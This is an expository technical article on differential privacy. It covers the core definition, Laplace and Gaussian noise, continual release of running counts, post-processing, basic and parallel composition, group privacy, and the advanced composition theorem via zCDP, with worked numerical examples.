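# Composition in Differential Privacy and the Binary Tree Mechanism for Continual Release

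## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what is continual release?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation publishes statistics about people. It limits how much the published results can depend on any one person's data. Organisations usually meet it by adding random noise of a known size to their figures. The idea dates from 2006, and organisations that have since deployed it include large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

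Even ordinary summary counts can reveal private information. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer that pays for its staff's health benefits and so sees counts such as the number of employees in treatment for cancer. Suppose the count is 12 on Monday, a new person joins on Tuesday, and the count is 13 on Wednesday. Neither count identifies anyone, but if nothing else has changed, the difference reveals that the new employee is in treatment for cancer. This is called a differencing attack, and it can also work on a dataset that doesn't change. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives an example with two queries to the same dataset, one counting the people with some trait and the other counting the people with that trait who are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists.

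Removing names does not protect anyone here, because the employer already knows who joined. Publishing approximate figures can, but only if the approximation is coarse enough. Vadhan recounts a result of Dinur and Nissim that an attacker with enough approximate statistics can rebuild almost the entire dataset. Deciding how much noise is enough requires a definition of privacy.

### The definition

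Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in the data of one person. Write M for the mechanism, meaning the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ.

The only randomness in this inequality comes from the mechanism. The guarantee holds regardless of where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. The original form is pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) sets out this form and is the journal version of their 2006 conference paper. When δ > 0, the guarantee is called approximate differential privacy.

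Authors disagree about what "differ in the data of one person" means. Some mean that one record is added or removed, while others mean that one record is replaced with another. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) uses replacement and notes that the choice changes ε by a factor of two. This makes sense because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Anyone comparing two published values of ε should first check which definition each one uses.

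The parameter ε limits how much more likely one person's record can make any outcome. At ε = 0.1 the limit is a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. If an attacker knows every record except one and thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining person is ill, seeing the output of a pure mechanism with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 73%. With ε = 0.1, it can rise to at most 52.5%.

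The same limit applies to statistical tests. For pure differential privacy, Dwork and colleagues bound a test's chance of a correct detection by e^ε times its chance of a false alarm. At ε = 1, a test for illness that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people will therefore detect at most about 14% of ill people. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) also states the approximate version in these terms, with δ added to the upper bound on the detection rate.

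Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from learning about people in general. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and an attacker who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. The attacker would have drawn that conclusion whether or not Alice's record was in the study, so the guarantee permits it.

### Why δ has to be very small

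Roughly, δ is the probability with which the ε limit may fail, and the definition does not limit how bad the failure is. Vadhan reads δ as an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe such as the publication of the whole dataset. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) mentions the "catastrophe mechanism", which picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's raw record. Changing one record affects the output only if the mechanism picks that record, which happens with probability 1/n. The mechanism therefore satisfies (0, 1/n)-differential privacy, with ε at its strictest possible value, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

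The common advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n. With n = 1,000 people and δ = 10⁻⁶, a mechanism could still publish a random record, but only about once in a thousand runs. Steinke suggests a δ of 10⁻⁶ or less with an ε of around 1.

Vadhan shows that a tiny δ cannot replace ε. Changing one record at a time turns any dataset of n people into any other in at most n steps, and with ε = 0 each step changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ. If δ is at most 1/(2n), the probabilities of an outcome on two completely different datasets differ by at most 1/2, and the output is close to useless as a statistic. If δ is larger, the definition allows a mechanism that publishes a random person's record half the time. The multiplicative term avoids this problem because n steps at ε = 0.1 allow a total factor of e^(0.1n), which leaves plenty of room for different datasets to give different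 answers.

When δ > 0, the inequality must hold for sets of outputs, so checking single outputs is not enough. In Vadhan's counterexample, a mechanism publishes the entire dataset alongside a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ. Each output has probability at most δ, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality for every single output even though it provides no privacy.

### Sensitivity and noise

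The noise a statistic needs depends on how far one person can move it. Let f be a statistic with d numerical components. Its L1 sensitivity, Δ₁, is the largest possible sum of absolute changes between neighbours:

Δ₁ = max ( |f₁(x) − f₁(x′)| + … + |f_d(x) − f_d(x′)| ).

Its L2 sensitivity, Δ₂, is the largest Euclidean length of the same change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two sensitivities are equal for a single number, and both are 1 for a count. They can differ when one person affects several numbers. If a release consists of 100 counts and one person can change each by 1, then Δ₁ = 100 and Δ₂ = 10.

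The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each component, drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ₁/ε. This distribution has density e^(−|z|/b)/(2b), which peaks at zero and decays exponentially on both sides. Shifting the peak by a distance s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(s/b). Across all components, the shifts between neighbours sum to at most Δ₁, so the total factor is at most e^(Δ₁/b) = e^ε, which proves that the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

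The employer's count has sensitivity 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has scale 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 95% of published counts fall within 3 of the truth. If the published figure is 14, the density there is proportional to e⁻¹ for a true count of 13 and e⁻² for a true count of 12. The ratio is e, the largest that ε = 1 allows. A published 12.5 would be equally likely under either count. If the employer subtracts Monday's noisy count from Wednesday's to look for a change of 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2. The two releases together also have a weaker privacy guarantee than one, with ε at most 2 by the simplest composition rule. The noise doesn't grow with the number of people counted, so an error of 3 that matters for an office is negligible for a city.

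The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ instead. Far out in the tails of a normal distribution, a small shift changes the density by an unbounded factor, so this mechanism cannot satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε. It does satisfy the approximate kind, and Steinke gives the exact relation. With Q(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, it amounts to

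δ = Q(εσ/Δ₂ − Δ₂/(2σ)) − e^ε · Q(εσ/Δ₂ + Δ₂/(2σ)).

For the same count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives σ ≈ 4.2, with 95% of errors within about 8. In experiments, Balle and Wang (2018, *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*) found that computing σ from exact normal probabilities reduces the noise variance by at least a third compared with the older, approximate formula.

For one count, Gaussian noise has three times the standard deviation of Laplace noise and adds a δ to the privacy guarantee. But Gaussian noise scales with Δ₂, so it does better on the 100 counts above. It would need a standard deviation of about 42 on each count, compared with about 141 for Laplace noise.

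### Publishing again and again

So far the dataset has been fixed and the organisation has published once. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, pointed out that much data analysis instead requires repeated releases as data arrives. Their example is a website where people check whether their symptoms might be H1N1 flu. Visitors give their age, sex and zip code and answer questions about fever and sore throat. Health officials want to track regional conditions as the answers come in so they can organise a better response, and a single private total at the end of the season would be of little use to them. Chan, Shi and Song (2010), in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, studied the same problem for websites that regularly update published statistics, such as lists of currently popular items. According to Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan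 (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, many intended uses of differential privacy involve this kind of continual release.

In continual release, data arrive as a stream of T entries x₁, x₂, …, x_T. After each entry, the mechanism publishes an updated output using only the entries received so far. The basic task is to keep a running count. Each entry is 1 if an event happened at that step (for example, a visitor reported a fever) and 0 otherwise, and at every step t the mechanism publishes an estimate a_t of the running sum s_t = x₁ + … + x_t.

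The privacy inequality is the same as before, with the whole sequence (a₁, …, a_T) as the output. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* compares the two models. Changing one record in the single-release model affects one answer, while changing x_t in the continual-release model can affect the output at step t and every later output. An attacker may look at all of these outputs together.

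Neighbouring streams have the same length. Real systems have clocks, and so do attackers, so Dwork and colleagues put a "nothing happened" entry where a missing event would have been, rather than closing the gap. They distinguish two levels of protection:

- Under event-level privacy, neighbouring streams differ in one entry. The outputs hide whether a particular visit to the flu site took place.
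- Under user-level privacy, neighbouring streams may differ in everything one person contributed, however many entries that is and wherever they fall. The outputs hide whether the person ever used the site.

Event-level privacy is enough for the flu site if each person visits about once, but it is much too weak for a search engine, where one user's history may contain thousands of entries.

Harrison and Leeman measure accuracy over T outputs in three ways, all for the worst possible stream: maximum error, mean squared error, and the largest expected squared error at any single step. Maximum error is the expected size of the largest error, E[max_t |a_t − s_t|]. Mean squared error is the expected average of the squared errors, E[(1/T) · Σ_t (a_t − s_t)²]. Maximum error suits a health office that raises an alarm whenever the count crosses a threshold, because one bad output can do damage. Mean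 squared error matters more in machine learning, where an algorithm uses the entire sequence. The two can differ greatly for the same noise. For example, independent Laplace noise of scale 1 at each of 1,000 steps has a mean squared error of 2, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4, but a maximum error of about 7.5.

Outputs with that noise would be accurate enough for most purposes but not private, because each new output uses the same people's data as the ones before it. Suppose the flu site adds fresh noise of scale 1 at every step, and no fevers come in for 400 steps before and 400 steps after some visit. An attacker can repeat the employer's attack using the average of the 400 outputs on each side of the visit. The noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the difference between the averages almost certainly reveals whether that visitor reported a fever.

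Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises all T running sums by 1, so the sequence has sensitivity Δ₁ = T, and the Laplace mechanism must add noise of scale T/ε to every output. For 1,000 steps at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is more than the largest possible count of 1,000.

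## Why can a private output be processed freely, and how do privacy costs add up?

Organisations usually round or combine a private mechanism's outputs and publish more figures later, and readers do their own calculations with the results. Calculations that use only private outputs cause no further privacy loss, a property known as post-processing. Further releases computed from the same data add to the privacy loss, and composition theorems bound the total.

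### Post-processing

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism, and let F be any function that takes M's output and has no other access to the data. Running M on the data and then F on the result is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. Vadhan proves this in a few lines. Suppose first that F is deterministic. For any set S of final results, let F⁻¹(S) be the preimage of S, meaning all the outputs of M that F turns into members of S. The final result lands in S exactly when M's output lands in F⁻¹(S), so

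Pr[F(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ F⁻¹(S)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ F⁻¹(S)] + δ = e^ε · Pr[F(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to the set F⁻¹(S). For example, an employer that rounds its noisy count to a whole number publishes 13 whenever the noisy count falls between 12.5 and 13.5, and M's privacy guarantee already covers that interval.

A randomised F can be treated as tossing all its coins before it starts. For any fixed outcome of the tosses, F is deterministic, so the inequality holds. Because e^ε and δ are the same for every outcome, averaging both sides over the outcomes gives the inequality for F itself. The coins must be independent of both the data and M's noise, since a function with access to the noise could subtract it and recover the true count.

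Post-processing includes rounding, replacing negative counts with zero, adding up the released figures for several offices and training a model on released figures. It also includes anything an attacker does with the figures, however much computing power the attacker has. One noisy answer can therefore be reused each time a question is repeated, with no further privacy loss. If ten managers ask for Monday's count and the employer gives them all the same noisy figure, the total privacy loss is ε. Drawing fresh noise for each manager would let them average their ten figures and get closer to the true count.

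The theorem no longer applies once someone consults the raw data again. Suppose the employer redraws the noise until the published count is within 1 of the true count. A published 13.5 then rules out a true count of 12, so the release is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

Statistical agencies face a less obvious version of this problem when they must publish certain totals exactly. They may add noise to detailed figures and then adjust them to match those totals. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) notes that the post-processing theorem does not in general cover this adjustment, because only someone with access to the confidential data can make it. The adjustment may still preserve privacy, and the paper proves separately that some common adjustments are ε-differentially private, but an agency needs such a proof for the method it uses.

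### Guarantees that processing can weaken

Some other definitions of privacy do not survive post-processing. One is probabilistic differential privacy, which relaxes pure differential privacy. The pure definition requires that the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability on x to its probability on x′, never exceed ε. The probabilistic definition lets the loss exceed ε with probability at most δ, which matches the rough reading of δ in the previous section. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) describes it as arguably more intuitive than approximate differential privacy but rarely used, and notes that post-processing can violate it.

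A small example shows how. Take e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.1, and a mechanism with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability on x | Probability on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 |

On x, only output A breaks the limit of 2, and it occurs with probability 0.1, so the mechanism meets the probabilistic definition. If A and B are merged into a single output, that output has probability 0.5 on x and 0.2 on its neighbor. The ratio is 2.5, so on x the mechanism breaks the limit half the time. Approximate differential privacy still holds, because 0.5 is no more than 2 × 0.2 + 0.1.

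Post-processing can also break a guarantee that limits how far the privacy loss strays from its average. In an example from *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), a mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a secret value of 1 or −1, and a function then reports only whether the noisy value is very high, very low, or in between. Nearly every result is "in between", which reveals nothing, so the average loss falls almost to zero. The losses from the rare extreme results are then too far above the average for the original guarantee to hold.

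Post-processing takes more care when the output itself determines the privacy level. Ordinarily an organisation fixes ε before it runs the mechanism. In the accuracy-first approach, an analyst instead fixes the target accuracy, starts with heavy noise and reduces it step by step until the result is accurate enough. The final ε depends on the data, and the analyst learns it only afterwards. This type of guarantee is called ex-post privacy. In its original, pure form, the privacy loss at each output y is at most ε(y).

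Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, examined which versions of ex-post privacy still hold after post-processing. They first had to define what this means, because a bound that is a function of the original output does not apply to a processed one. Suppose a mechanism publishes a figure along with its noise level, and the noise level determines a bound between 0.1 and 10. If a newspaper reprints the figure without the noise level, readers can't tell which bound applies and must assume 10 to be safe, even if the true bound was 0.1. Räisä and colleagues avoid this by having the mechanism return a pair (y, ε), where ε is the bound. Later processing may use both parts but cannot change ε.

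With this change, they proved that pure ex-post privacy survives post-processing when the outputs are discrete or continuous. The probabilistic version does not, because it includes ordinary probabilistic differential privacy as a special case, and that does not survive post-processing either. They left open whether a version modelled on approximate differential privacy does.

The pure version is too strict for the Brownian mechanism, a Gaussian method that publishes the same statistic with less and less noise. It correlates the noise so that the latest release contains all the information in the earlier ones, and the costs of the releases therefore do not accumulate. To cover this mechanism, Räisä and colleagues used a version based on Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average over outputs. For a fixed α > 1, it requires

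E[ e^((1−α)ε) · (p(y, ε)/p′(y, ε))^α ] ≤ 1,

where p and p′ are the output densities on x and x′, and the average is over outputs (y, ε) on x′. A high likelihood ratio is acceptable if it is rare enough or if the mechanism reports a large ε alongside it. Merging outputs that have the same ε replaces their likelihood ratios with a weighted average, and the α-th power of an average is at most the average of the α-th powers. Post-processing therefore cannot raise the left-hand side.

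In one experiment, Räisä and colleagues generated synthetic records from a census dataset, trying up to seven values of ε between 0.01 and 1. They stopped when a classifier trained on the synthetic records was accurate enough on a separate set of real ones. Training the classifier was post-processing, but the accuracy check used real records, so they also added noise to the check and counted its privacy loss. Over 50 runs, the method roughly met its accuracy targets while keeping ε low. These ε values are for Rényi differential privacy at α = 20, so they are not directly comparable with the ε of pure differential privacy.

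### Basic composition

Now suppose that an organisation runs k mechanisms M₁, …, M_k on the same data, with independent noise, and publishes all the outputs. If each M_j is ε_j-differentially private, basic composition guarantees that the combined release is (ε₁ + … + ε_k)-differentially private. Steinke proves this by multiplying likelihood ratios. Because the noise is independent, the probability of a list of outputs y₁, …, y_k is the product of their separate probabilities, and

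Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] = ∏_j ( Pr[M_j(x) = y_j] / Pr[M_j(x′) = y_j] ) ≤ ∏_j e^(ε_j) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k).

For continuous outputs, densities replace the probabilities. Independent noise matters because if the employer added the same random number to Monday's count and Wednesday's, subtracting one published figure from the other would give the exact change.

Two counts with ε = 1 each therefore have a total of ε = 2 for anyone on the staff on both days. An attacker who starts out 50% certain about such a person can become at most 88% certain, compared with 73% after one count. For the employee who joined on Tuesday, the total is ε = 1, because Monday's count did not include her.

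Both parameters add up in approximate differential privacy, so if each of k mechanisms M_j is (ε_j, δ_j)-differentially private, the combined release is (Σε_j, Σδ_j)-differentially private. Vadhan's proof uses the fact that an (ε, δ) guarantee is equivalent to a pure ε guarantee that holds outside an event of probability at most δ, where the event may differ between x and x′. The probability that at least one of the k mechanisms has such an event occur is at most Σδ_j, and when none occurs, the argument for pure privacy applies.

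These sums grow quickly. If the employer publishes a count on each of 250 working days, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ each time, the totals are ε = 25 and δ = 0.00025. The δ is still small, but e²⁵ is about 72 billion, so the guarantee is very weak. To keep the total at ε = 1 using Laplace noise, the employer would have to release each day's count with ε = 0.004, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 350.

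Because privacy costs add, software can also track them automatically. *Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) describes PINQ, a system that lets analysts without privacy expertise query sensitive data. The data's owner gives each analyst an allowance. Before running a query, PINQ calculates its privacy cost, then subtracts that from the allowance or refuses the query if too little remains. The prototype took only 613 lines of code. The costs still add when an analyst chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, although the proof above doesn't cover that case.

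Some definitions of privacy do not guarantee composition. Among them are definitions that limit what an attacker could conclude given assumed beliefs about the data. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs mechanisms that satisfy definitions of this type and leak nothing when run once, but offer no meaningful privacy after as few as two runs. For example, suppose three people are each ill with probability 1/2, independently. Each time a mechanism runs, it randomly chooses whether to publish if the number of ill people among all three is even, or if the number among the first two is even. Either fact alone reveals nothing about any one person's health, but the two together reveal whether the third person is ill. Differential privacy rules out even a single run of this mechanism, because changing whether the first person is ill reverses the published fact, whichever one is chosen.

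### Can the total be smaller?

Basic composition gives an upper bound on the total privacy loss, and Steinke shows that for pure differential privacy this bound is sometimes exact. Suppose we add independent Laplace noise of scale k/ε to each of k statistics, so that each release is (ε/k)-differentially private and basic composition gives a total of ε. Suppose also that changing one record raises every statistic by exactly 1. If every output is above the true value on both datasets, then each output is closer by 1 to the true value on the dataset with the higher values, which makes its density there larger by a factor of e^(ε/k). Across the k releases these factors multiply to exactly e^ε, so the combined release doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any smaller ε.

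Running counts have this form because the first entry of a stream counts towards all of them. So if the flu site adds fresh noise of scale 1 to each of 1,000 running counts, the exact pure guarantee is ε = 1,000.

But the outputs that produce the full loss are very rare. On the dataset with the higher values, all k noise terms must be positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). That is about one in a thousand for 10 releases and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100. The pure differential privacy guarantee must hold for these outputs however unlikely they are. Allowing a small δ lets us ignore them, and the total ε can then grow roughly with the square root of k.

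### Analyses of separate parts of the data

The total ε is also lower when one record cannot affect every release. Suppose the employer has 20 offices and publishes a noisy count for each, with ε = 1 per count. If each employee belongs to only one office, adding or removing one person changes the input to only one of the mechanisms. The other 19 receive the same data as before, so their likelihood ratios are exactly 1, and the total ε is 1 rather than the 20 given by basic composition.

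This rule is called parallel composition. McSherry states it for analyses with the same ε. In *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*, Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021) give the version for different values, where the total is the largest ε_j, and note that each analysis may also use the outputs of earlier ones. Räisä and colleagues rely on the same idea in their experiment. Their training and validation records did not overlap, so they counted only the larger of the privacy losses from the two uses.

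Each person must appear in only one part. If some staff are counted at two offices, removing one of them changes the inputs to both counts. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that parallel composition also fails when neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement, because the old record may belong to one part and the new record to another. Two counts then change, and the total privacy loss can be as high as the sum of the two largest ε_j. For this reason, Vadhan's method for publishing a count for every category in a dataset runs each count at ε/2.

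Event-level privacy for streams also replaces an entry, but it avoids this problem because the new entry stays at the same time step. If the flu site publishes a separate total for each day at ε = 1, the whole series has a total privacy loss of ε = 1, however many days it covers. Anyone can then add up the daily totals without further privacy loss, although the noise in them adds up too.

Many sets of analyses overlap only partly in the records they use. If the employer publishes counts for 20 offices and 10 age bands, each person appears in one office and one band. Adding or removing a person affects two of the 30 counts, so if each count has ε = 1, the total ε is 2. In general, when one record is added or removed, the total is at most the largest sum of ε_j over the analyses that any single record could affect.

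Finding that maximum can be difficult when analysts write their own queries. Smith and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard as the number of queries grows, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They draw a graph with a point for each query and a line between any two queries that could include the same record, then colour the points so that linked queries have different colours. Queries of the same colour are disjoint, so together they lose only as much privacy as one query. If all queries have the same ε, the total privacy loss is therefore at most ε times the number of colours. Using more colours than necessary overstates the loss, but the limit still holds. On real census queries, accounting for the overlaps reduced the noise by 36% on average and by 58.5% at best.

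### When several entries change

Differential privacy also implies a weaker guarantee for datasets that differ in several records. If x and x′ differ in g records, changing them one at a time and applying the definition at each step gives a result called group privacy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(gε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((g−1)ε)).

The δ term grows faster than in composition because each step multiplies the δ carried over from the remaining steps by e^ε. Vadhan rounds the total up to g · e^(gε) · δ.

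For pure privacy, the privacy parameter for a group of g entries is gε. If a visitor contributes five entries to the flu site and the event-level guarantee is ε = 0.2, the guarantee for that visitor's whole history is ε = 1. A search engine user with 1,000 entries would need an event-level ε of 0.001 for the same protection.

When δ is positive, the guarantee can become meaningless if enough entries change. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a δ of about 0.00009 for five changed entries and about 0.013 for ten. For 15 it gives a value above 1, which places no limit on how much the output probabilities can differ. δ grows much more slowly when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.1, 15 changed entries give an ε of 1.5 and a δ of about 0.00003.

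Group privacy also explains why processing data before a private analysis can weaken the privacy guarantee. If changing one original record can alter up to c records in the processed dataset, an ε-private analysis of that dataset is cε-private with respect to the original data. McSherry uses this rule to calculate the privacy loss from operations in PINQ. Filtering records has c = 1, while grouping them has c = 2 because changing a group amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. An unrestricted join matches records from two datasets and has no limit on c, since one record may match any number of others. PINQ therefore needs a restricted form of join.

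## When do privacy costs grow only with the square root of the number of releases?

Under the advanced composition theorem, the total ε of k releases grows roughly with √k when each release has a small ε, there are at least a few dozen releases, and the organisation accepts a small δ. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total of ε = 10, while a modern form of the advanced theorem gives about 5.8 with δ = 10⁻⁶. The total can be lower because only very rare outputs produce the full loss of 10, and δ accounts for them.

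### The privacy loss as a random variable

Fix two neighbouring datasets x and x′, run M on x, and call the output Y. The privacy loss is

Z = ln( Pr[M(x) = Y] / Pr[M(x′) = Y] ).

Z is random because Y is. If Z is positive, the output is more likely under the true dataset x than under x′. If Z is negative, the output is more likely under x′ and misleads the attacker. An attacker who starts out thinking that x and x′ are equally likely has odds of e^Z to 1 in favour of x after seeing the output. Steinke points out that the best statistical tests for telling x from x′ all compare this log ratio with a threshold. The distribution of Z therefore describes everything an attacker could learn about which dataset is real.

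An example is randomised response, a survey method in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and give the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, they answer truthfully 52.5% of the time. For someone whose true answer is yes, saying "yes" has a privacy loss of 0.1 and saying "no" has a loss of −0.1.

Now suppose this person answers the same question 100 times, with fresh randomness each time. As in the proof of basic composition, the likelihood ratios of independent releases multiply, so their logarithms add. The total loss over k releases is

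Z = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k.

In the survey, the total loss Z is 0.1 times the number of "yes" answers minus 0.1 times the number of "no" answers. It reaches the basic composition limit of 10 only if all 100 answers are "yes", which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. On average, 52.5 answers are "yes" and 47.5 are "no", so the average of Z is 0.5.

### Why the average loss is so small

For any ε-differentially private mechanism, Z lies between −ε and ε, because the definition bounds the likelihood ratio with x and x′ in either order. The variance of Z is therefore at most ε².

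The mean is much smaller than ε. It could equal ε only if every output were e^ε times as likely on x as on x′, but the probabilities on each dataset must add up to 1. If some outputs are more likely on x, others must be more likely on x′. In symbols,

E[e^(−Z)] = Σ_y Pr[M(x) = y] · ( Pr[M(x′) = y] / Pr[M(x) = y] ) = Σ_y Pr[M(x′) = y] = 1.

Steinke combines this with Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables. For Z between −ε and ε and any number t, the lemma gives

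E[e^(tZ)] ≤ exp( t·E[Z] + t²ε²/2 ).

Setting t = −1 makes the left-hand side 1, so −E[Z] + ε²/2 cannot be negative, and E[Z] ≤ ε²/2.

At ε = 0.1, the mean loss is at most 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum. At ε = 1, the bound is 0.5, half the maximum, so the advantage over basic composition is much smaller. For a count with Laplace noise, the actual means are about 0.0048 and 0.37.

Over k independent releases, the means and variances add, so the total loss has a mean of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the mean is at most 0.5 and the standard deviation is at most 1, so a total loss of 10 would be at least 9.5 standard deviations above the mean.

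### The 2010 theorem

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, turned this observation into a general theorem. Suppose that each of k mechanisms is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Then for any δ′ > 0, the combined release is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

Dwork and colleagues needed the theorem for an algorithm that builds a private summary of a database, from which analysts can estimate the answers to a large set of queries. The algorithm works in rounds, each time giving more weight to the queries it has answered badly so far. Every round uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Dinur, Dwork and Nissim had already found the slower growth, but only for specific mechanisms and repeated use of one database. The 2010 theorem also covers someone whose data appears over a lifetime in many databases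 that different organisations run with different mechanisms.

The proof for pure mechanisms (δ = 0) has two steps. The first shows that it is enough to bound the probability of a large loss. Suppose that Z exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′. For any set S of outputs, split the outputs in S into those with a loss of at most ε′ and those with a larger loss. Each output in the first group is at most e^(ε′) times as likely on x as on x′, and the second group has a total probability of at most δ′ on x. Hence

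Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε′) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ′,

which is the definition of approximate differential privacy.

The second step bounds that probability. By a standard inequality, a sum of k independent terms between −ε and ε exceeds its mean by more than t·ε√k with probability at most e^(−t²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ′ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which is about 5.26 for δ′ = 10⁻⁶. The formula for ε′ therefore adds an upper bound on the mean loss, kε(e^ε − 1), to t times an upper bound on the standard deviation, ε√k. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, it gives 1.05 + 5.26 ≈ 6.31.

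The theorem also holds when an analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. The losses may then depend on one another, so the proof needs a different inequality.

Later work lowered the bound on the mean loss. The 2010 paper used ε(e^ε − 1) per release, which is about twice as large as necessary when ε is small. Dwork and Rothblum halved it in 2016, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* lowered it to ε²/2 the same year. Smith's lecture notes *Advanced Composition* (2025) use ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This is the mean loss of randomised response, so no smaller bound can hold for every ε-private mechanism. At ε = 1 the four bounds are 1.72, 0.86, 0.5 and 0.46.

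### Why the central limit theorem is not enough

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent losses is close to a normal distribution, so a normal curve gives an estimate of the total ε, but not a guarantee. A normal variable with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5.25 with a probability of one in a million, which would suggest ε′ ≈ 5.25 for the 100 releases.

The approximation error is too large. The Berry–Esseen theorem, the standard version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error bound, guarantees normal probabilities only to within an amount of order 1/√k. Steinke notes that this error would be added directly to δ. With k = 100, it is of the order of 0.1, a hundred thousand times the intended δ of 10⁻⁶. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 10¹² releases.

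This error actually occurs in the survey example. The total loss can only take values 0.2 apart, and the most likely value has a probability of about 0.08. The cumulative distribution jumps by that amount near the middle, so a smooth curve must be wrong there by at least half of that, or about 0.04. The approximation might be much better in the tail, where the large losses are, but the Berry–Esseen bound doesn't show this because it is the same everywhere.

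### A sharper bound through zCDP

The usual modern proof avoids the problem by bounding the average of e^(tZ), which gives large weight to the rare high losses. It uses zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, a definition from *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. A mechanism is ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t > 0,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

The right-hand side equals the average of e^(tZ) when Z is normal with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. So the definition requires the upper tail of the privacy loss to be no heavier, in this sense, than that of a normal variable.

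The Gaussian mechanism meets the definition with equality. If x and x′ have true values μ and μ′, the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities at y is

(μ − μ′)(2y − μ − μ′) / (2σ²).

This is linear in y, so normally distributed noise gives a normally distributed privacy loss, with mean (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²) and variance twice the mean. For a statistic with several components, the same calculation gives ρ = Δ₂²/(2σ²).

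Unlike Dwork and Rothblum's earlier definition of concentrated privacy, which measured the loss from its own mean, zCDP survives post-processing.

The sharper composition theorem for k mechanisms, each ε-differentially private, now takes three steps.

1. **Convert each release to zCDP.** Putting E[Z] ≤ ε²/2 back into Hoeffding's lemma gives E[e^(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t+1)ε²/2), so every ε-private mechanism is (ε²/2)-zCDP.

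2. **Add the values of ρ.** For independent releases, the average of e^(t(Z₁ + … + Z_k)) is the product of the separate averages, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The combined release is therefore ρ-zCDP with ρ = kε²/2.

3. **Convert back to approximate differential privacy.** Whenever Z exceeds ε′, the quantity e^(t(Z − ε′)) is greater than 1, so the probability of this is at most the quantity's average. That gives Pr[Z > ε′] ≤ exp(t(t+1)ρ − tε′). The best choice of t is (ε′ − ρ)/(2ρ), which turns the bound into exp(−(ε′ − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives

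ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and ε′ is 0.5 + 5.26 ≈ 5.76.

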